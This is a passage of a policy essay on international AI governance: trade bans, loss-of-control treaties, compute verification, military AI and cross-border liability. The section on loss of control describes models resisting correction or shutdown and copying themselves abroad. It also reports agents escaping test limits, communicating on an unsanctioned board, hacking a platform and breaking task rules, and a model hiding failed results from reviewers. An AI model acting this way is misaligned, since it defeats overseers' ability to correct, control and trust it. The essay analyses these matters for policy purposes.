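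Such a duty would be hard to collect. Customs officers would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, when it enters the country and where it comes from. If a user in Jakarta asks a question and a server in Singapore answers it with a model trained in California, all four are open to argument. No WTO member is known to have charged such a duty. Indonesia came closest by creating a customs category for software and other digital goods, but it set the rate at zero and later promised the United States that it would abolish the category.

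Sixty-seven WTO members are also putting into effect an e-commerce agreement that rules out these duties between them, and 23 members had separately renewed the promise among themselves by May. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States objects to the WTO's head acting as the official keeper of the 67-member agreement, because the WTO as a whole has not adopted it.

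### Detecting AI in a supply chain

Trager and colleagues describe the ban's scope in two ways. In one passage members restrict "relevant AI products", and in another they require that any AI used to develop a product come from a certified country. The second version would be almost impossible to enforce in 2026. The designer of a washing machine may have used one model, the supplier of its motor another and the accountant a third, and none of these models leaves a trace in the machine. American agencies already struggle to find products developed with DeepSeek, even though they can question their own suppliers.

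A product's origin can be traced when its makers keep records. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies wood by following it through a chain of certified companies, because a plank doesn't show whether the forest was well managed. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A similar rule for AI could require importers to declare which models their suppliers used and fine them for false declarations. But AI use would be harder to trace than wood. A factory usually buys its wood from a few suppliers and keeps the invoices, but it may have no record of an employee consulting a free chatbot.

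A narrower ban would be more practical. Members could block uncertified models and products that contain or connect to one, such as cars and medical devices. Regulators already examine many of these products before sale. The washing machine would still be allowed in, and most of the pressure on its maker would disappear, but the developer would still lose its direct customers in member countries. The ban would not stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

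### Protectionism

A government could write a safety standard that suits its own companies, for example by accepting only tests from domestic laboratories and making foreign developers wait a year for an appointment. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote national interests, and that companies try to shape those rules in their own favour. In Lancieri's account, governments and companies have to trade off the risk that firms exploit differences between countries' rules against the risk that those differences fragment the market. Countries with similar interests may respond by forming clubs with common rules, but the high stakes also push them towards isolation.

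An international organisation could make protectionism harder, because a country would have to persuade others to adopt a biased standard. Trager and colleagues want countries without leading AI developers to have seats on its board. They also want a strong voice for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which might otherwise refuse to join. Most companies with the knowledge to write technical standards are in those countries, so poorer members would have good reason to check whether a proposed standard reduces a danger or merely raises their costs.

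### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU already charges importers for emissions released in making certain goods abroad. This carbon border charge took full legal effect in January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only reported emissions. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, and the EU is phasing it in until 2034. European producers have to pay for their emissions, and without the charge they could lose business to foreign producers that do not.

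Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and that the European carbon price is €75. Once the charge fully applies, the importer pays €150 per tonne of steel. If the steelmaker has already paid €25 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer pays €100. This gives the exporting country's government a reason to introduce its own carbon price, since it can then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market.

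The AI ban would be cruder than the carbon charge. The carbon charge rises with emissions, so a steelmaker that halves its emissions pays half as much even if its government does nothing. An AI developer that halved its risks would gain nothing until its whole country was certified. The EU can also calculate a carbon charge because emissions are measured in tonnes, and it can use a standard estimate when a factory supplies no data, but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model.

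The EU first applied its carbon border charge to a few bulky materials, for which the link between production and emissions is fairly clear. Members of an AI scheme could start just as narrowly. The EU's charge has still met strong opposition. India and China have called it protectionist, Russia began a WTO dispute over it in 2025, and that year the EU promised the United States to apply it more flexibly.

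### American retaliation

The United States has already used tariffs and the threat of them against other countries' digital rules. In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms (*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). That month, Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices, complaining that the EU had unfairly fined American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

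On 15 July the USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods after a year-long investigation. Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments were one of six grounds, which also included ethanol and illegal deforestation, so the tariff can't be attributed to digital rules alone. The tariff took effect a week later, with exemptions for some farm, aircraft, energy and other products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026). Brazil asked the WTO for a dispute panel in November, and the United States objected. Under WTO rules a country normally gets a panel the second time it asks, but the United States could appeal an unfavourable ruling to the Appellate Body, whose vacancies it will not let the WTO fill.

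Some countries have already promised not to discriminate against American technology. Jose cites an analysis of US trade deals with nine partners, which found that the United States threatened higher tariffs on other goods as it sought commitments on digital matters such as data flows and equal treatment for American digital products. A country that promised equal treatment might break that promise by barring an uncertified American model, and Jose warns that some of these deals may lack the exceptions that WTO agreements provide.

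A country will stay out if it expects to lose more from retaliatory American tariffs than it would gain by joining. The United States can also withhold technology. Foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, when the US government forced the company to withdraw them. If a member had to enforce the ban to keep its own certificate, it could not quietly exempt American AI and would have to choose between the United States and the other members.

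The aviation system did not face this problem, because the United States helped found it and enforces its standards. An AI scheme would be far stronger with American membership. Joining might appeal to the United States as a way to press other countries to control their developers, but it would have to accept an outside audit of its own regulation.

Countries that fear retaliation could start with a procurement rule that lets public bodies buy only certified AI. Trade agreements leave governments more freedom over their own purchases than over private imports, and many countries already restrict what their officials may use. But this rule would put much less pressure on developers. If public bodies bought 12% of the output of the firm in the earlier example, the firm would lose only 1.2 in profit by not complying, but would have to spend 4 to comply.

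## Agreements against losing control of advanced AI

Loss of control would mean that one or more AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Trade penalties may push a foreign developer to be more careful, but they would not protect the country that imposes them if the developer lost control anyway. Researchers who take the danger seriously therefore want governments to agree on limits in advance.

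### Why a border would not help

People who expect a loss of control usually start from how developers train models. Training rewards answers and actions that score well, so a model may learn to pursue high scores, or some other aim, instead of what its developers wanted. A capable model with such an aim has a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, because either would prevent it from reaching that aim. If it can also write software, earn money and break into computers, it could copy itself to servers in several countries, and closing one data centre would not stop it.

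The danger grows if developers let AI build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each generation could take less time to build than the one before, leaving people less time to check it.

A country that banned AI would still rely on foreign banks, undersea cables and imported medicines, and a hostile AI system could disrupt these without using any computer inside the country. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, similarly argues that AI risks in general are hard to contain with national rules and that no country can remain unaffected by them.

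Small failures are easier for a country to keep out. If an escaped AI system can do no more than a skilled criminal, a hospital can defend itself with software updates and backups, as it would against any other attack. Being in another country stops offering protection only if the system can outdo defenders everywhere, and experts disagree about how soon that could happen, or whether it will.

### Incidents, warnings and forecasts

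Some AI agents have already broken out of the limits people set for them. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data, according to a House of Commons committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident that month. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute had set very hard tasks, and that faulty set-ups sometimes led agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

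In both incidents, people noticed and could still intervene, so neither was a full loss of control. The incidents show that agents sometimes overstep their limits, but not that an agent could keep people from stopping it.

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute believed this but was "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute knew of no method that ensures a model consistently does what its developers intend. The institute also wrote that, by Anthropic's figures, AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than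 1% in February.

The institute found in tests that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Bad results are also inconclusive, because a model might take risks in what it believes is only an exercise.

Forecasts about advanced AI differ widely. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In a debate that month, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and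 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, assuming that it happens this century.

Only Christiano's forecast is about losing control. AI could outperform every expert and still obey people, or it could escape control before reaching that level. The later dates may also be too late, because most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most.

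The forecast date affects whether governments have time to agree on a treaty. They negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. A treaty that slow would come too late if Christiano's forecast is right, but the median expert's forecast would leave time to write one and revise it.

### Ten developers and one country's ban

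A hypothetical example shows why one country can achieve so little. If ten developers work independently and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that reaches everyone, the chance that all ten avoid it in a given year is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the combined risk is about 9.6% a year.

| What changes | Combined risk per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% |
| A country with no developer bans AI | 9.6% |
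| A country stops its only developer | 8.6% |
| All ten developers halve their risk | 4.9% |
| Nine developers stop and one continues | 1.0% |

A country that stops its developer gives up all the benefits of having one and removes less than one percentage point of the risk it shares with the rest of the world. It would gain far more from an agreement under which all ten developers kept working but halved the risk they create.

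Stopping one developer could even raise the total risk. If the other nine rushed to win its customers, and the risk from each rose from 1% to 1.2%, the total would rise to 10.3%. The risks may also not be independent. If all ten developers used the same flawed method and would fail together, the combined risk would be close to 1%, and stopping one would change almost nothing.

The US nuclear regulator aims for a much lower risk, less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor each year. If ten AI developers each met that standard, their combined risk would be about 0.1% a year. Nuclear engineers can estimate their risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable method.

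### Four proposals compared

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and proposes a "conditional" treaty that would pause a model only if inspectors found its risk unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants a halt without waiting for such a finding. Its draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

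*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out a plan that countries other than the superpowers could begin by themselves. Burnham's "Manchester Compact", which he proposed on 30 November 2026, is much less demanding.

| | Who must join | What it limits | How members check | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | The United States and China, among others | Models above a training threshold that inspectors find too risky | Audits of models and firms, and tracking of chips | No fixed penalty; trade and shared benefits would attract them |
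| MIRI's agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | The scale of training, and dangerous research | Extensive verification, because trust is low | Members act to prevent dangerous development there |
| Middle-power plan | Countries with 20% of world GDP and 20% of its people | Development of superintelligence | A separate verification system, such as MIRI's | Penalties that rise from export controls to economic isolation |
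| Manchester Compact | The G20, a group of large economies | Not yet settled; four broad principles | Independent experts | None announced |

Under the conditional treaty, governments would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Earlier proposals put that threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Public AI safety institutes would examine each large model during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the work. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory continue above the threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt it.

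Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to persuade the public. The campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that it is safe, as in other high-risk industries. Nobody can yet certify that an advanced model is safe, so a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's rule would stop every model above the threshold. Under Righetti's approach, a dangerous model could go ahead if the evidence of danger was unclear. The conditional treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's rule, since developers must convince the institutes.

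The agreement proposed by MIRI would keep today's safe uses of AI available. *The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) compares it to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face a common threat, and considers the usual comparison with nuclear non-proliferation inadequate. Article I of a related draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would oblige members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous AI development in countries that had not joined.

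### Starting without the superpowers

The middle-power plan is the only one of the four that addresses the position of most countries, which have no leading developer and little influence over the countries that do. Its threshold could be met, if only just, by the European Union and India together. The European Union has roughly a sixth of the world's output and about a twentieth of its people, while India has 4% of the output and about a sixth of the people.

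Members would not export AI hardware or software to outsiders or import AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, all members would impose the next penalty together, so that the outsider could not retaliate against only one of them. Such a group would have more leverage than its share of AI sales suggests. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

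In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence, arguing that dangerous AI research amounts to an imminent armed attack. Most governments would probably reject that claim. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Threatening to attack a nuclear-armed superpower's data centres could also cause the war the plan is meant to prevent.

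The United States could draw members away one at a time by offering one country cheaper chips or threatening another with tariffs. Heavy penalties for leaving would help hold the group together, but they would also discourage countries from joining. The plan's designers acknowledge that timing is another weakness, because a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may accept even complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory. Anthropic's figures on automated research suggest that there may be little time to add members gradually.

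### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on four "guardrails". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
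- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long. His government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

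That order makes sense for loss of control, because a British law would not bind developers in California or Hangzhou. But Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so Britain could regulate at least some frontier AI work itself. It would then have a tested rule to offer other countries.

The main advantage of a G20 compact is that the group includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both. However, G20 leaders normally adopt only what every member accepts, and their declarations are not binding. The former minister Darren Jones has called for a firmer agreement, a "multi-national treaty" on the safe development of superintelligence (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

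### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control", while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries still agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel is the most concrete result so far, and it can stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

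The results of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both descriptions are compatible with almost any policy. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, so trust was evidently low.

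The only account of an understanding on military AI comes from the US side. The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

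### An exchange between two developers

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in stages over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and a better model has a lower figure. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work together. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy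 to game. Developers could also respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. That can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

Two developers can agree on a measure faster than two hundred governments can. But if only two of the ten developers in the earlier example halved their risk, the total would fall from 9.6% to 8.6%, about the same as if one developer had stopped. Either developer could also abandon a voluntary limit if a competitor pulled ahead.

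### How inspectors could check a limit

A limit on training is easier to check than most rules about software, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, the site would need 14 megawatts, which an inspector could notice in electricity records or infrared images.

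With a threshold of 10²⁴, the same month's work would need only 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories use. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but is harder to enforce. The threshold also has to keep falling as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result halved each year, a model that took 10²⁵ calculations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years.

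Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of checks by feasibility. Customs and financial records, which can reveal who buys chips, are the easiest to use, followed by remote sensing and then on-site inspections. Devices inside the chips that report their location or use need more research, and governments might have to replace or refit chips already in service. None of these checks would easily reveal a better training method that a researcher devised on paper, although MIRI wants to restrict dangerous research too.

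### Restraint and the fear of a rival

Even a government that fears losing control of AI may fear its rival more. In another invented example, two countries each have one developer. Each developer that continues adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster for both countries. A country that stops while its rival continues also runs a 20-point risk that the rival will dominate it. The table gives the first country's total risk:

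| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 0% | 25% |
| Country continues | 5% | 10% |

Each country is safest if both stop, but stopping alone is the worst outcome. A country should stop only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. At exactly 75%, the risk is 6.25% whether it stops (a quarter of 25%) or continues (three-quarters of 5% plus a quarter of 10%). Even imperfect inspections can therefore make an agreement possible by raising each country's confidence that the other will stop.

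This works only if neither side cares more about winning than about safety. A government that valued leading the world in AI enough to accept the 5% risk would continue even if it were certain its rival had stopped. Better inspections would not deter it, though penalties might.

People disagree about halting the development of superintelligence because they disagree about whether any country could win the race to build it. If superintelligence would escape its developers' control, the first country to build it would gain nothing, and a country that held back would give its rival no advantage. If developers can keep it under control, the winner might gain lasting power over everyone else. People who expect developers to keep control therefore have good reason to oppose a halt that a rival could evade.

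Coordination also reduces flexibility. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review a threshold, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think the threshold may need revision every couple of months. A treaty could also lock in a bad measure or delay a model that would have helped cure a disease. Governments could reduce this problem with a framework convention, which settles general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. That makes agreement easier, but states can spend decades arguing over the protocols.

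Some researchers think any treaty is unrealistic for now. They would instead strengthen the existing network of summits, standards bodies and safety institutes, and let shared practices gradually become law. This approach does little harm if serious danger is decades away, but it offers no way to stop a reckless developer in the next three years.

### Another state's military AI

A country cannot opt out of another state's weapons. It can keep AI out of its own army and avoid the mistakes its own systems would make, but an enemy's drones would still reach it. Refusing AI could also weaken its defence if human crews reacted too slowly to stop an attack by hundreds of drones at once.

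Laws on civilian AI give no protection against losing control of military AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models in their proposed treaty, but the scheme for certifying countries covers only civilian AI.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A limit on training would not cover most of these weapons, since a drone can recognise a vehicle with a small model. Inspectors would also find it hard to check compliance with a rule on human control, because a software update could allow a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval to attack without it. The phrase Bessent used is also open to interpretation. A human is "involved" if an officer approves every strike, but arguably also if the officer only chose the area in which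 the drone may search for and attack targets.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of government experts until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, and a review conference was due to consider the group's work in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

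Narrower promises may be easier to obtain. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, but a ban on autonomous drones would require both to give up weapons they expect to use.

### Paying for harm that crosses a border

If prevention fails, victims need compensation, but national courts often cannot make a foreign company pay it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not go through with the claim, but it raised the questions of which country's court should hear such a case and which law should apply. Responsibility is harder to divide if a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American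 open-weight model and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient can probably sue the local firm, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

Governments faced similar questions about nuclear power. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 answer them with a few rules:

- the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even if it was not careless
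- victims claim only against the operator, not against the firms that supplied the parts
- the operator must carry insurance or other financial security
- the courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims
- the operator's liability may have an upper limit

Under these rules, a victim abroad does not have to prove which engineer made the mistake, but the limit on liability means she may not recover everything. The current Paris rules require the operator to cover at least €700 million, and a linked convention uses public money to bring the total to €1.5 billion. If an accident did €3 billion of damage and no country offered more, victims would receive half of what they lost.

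The conventions also bind only the states that join. The Soviet Union had joined neither when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the countries where fallout contaminated farmland. Those countries' governments compensated many of the farmers.

Tran considers strict liability, shared funds and a single responsible party as possible models for AI, but doubts that rival states will agree on them soon. Choosing the responsible party is also harder for AI than for a reactor, which has one operator and a fixed location. An AI system may have a developer, a cloud host, a business that adapts it and a user. If the law made the developer pay for all the damage, victims would have a rich defendant, but businesses would have less reason to use the model carefully and developers might stop releasing open-weight models. If only the local business had to pay, it might go bankrupt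 before compensating the victims.

Insurers have begun to offer policies for losses from chatbot errors, where the victim and the damage are easy to identify. A disaster as large as a nuclear accident would exceed what private insurers can cover, so governments would have to pay the rest. Tran questions whether taxpayers should pay for a private technology that may not produce a public good comparable to vaccination. No fund could make up for a permanent loss of control, though developers would have a reason to prevent smaller failures if they had to pay for them.

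A country can do part of this without an agreement. It could put a levy on AI services sold to its residents and use the money to compensate people harmed by AI, wherever the system came from. Victims would not have to find a foreign defendant or win a case abroad. But a developer that sold no AI services in the country would not contribute to the fund, even if its system had caused the harm.
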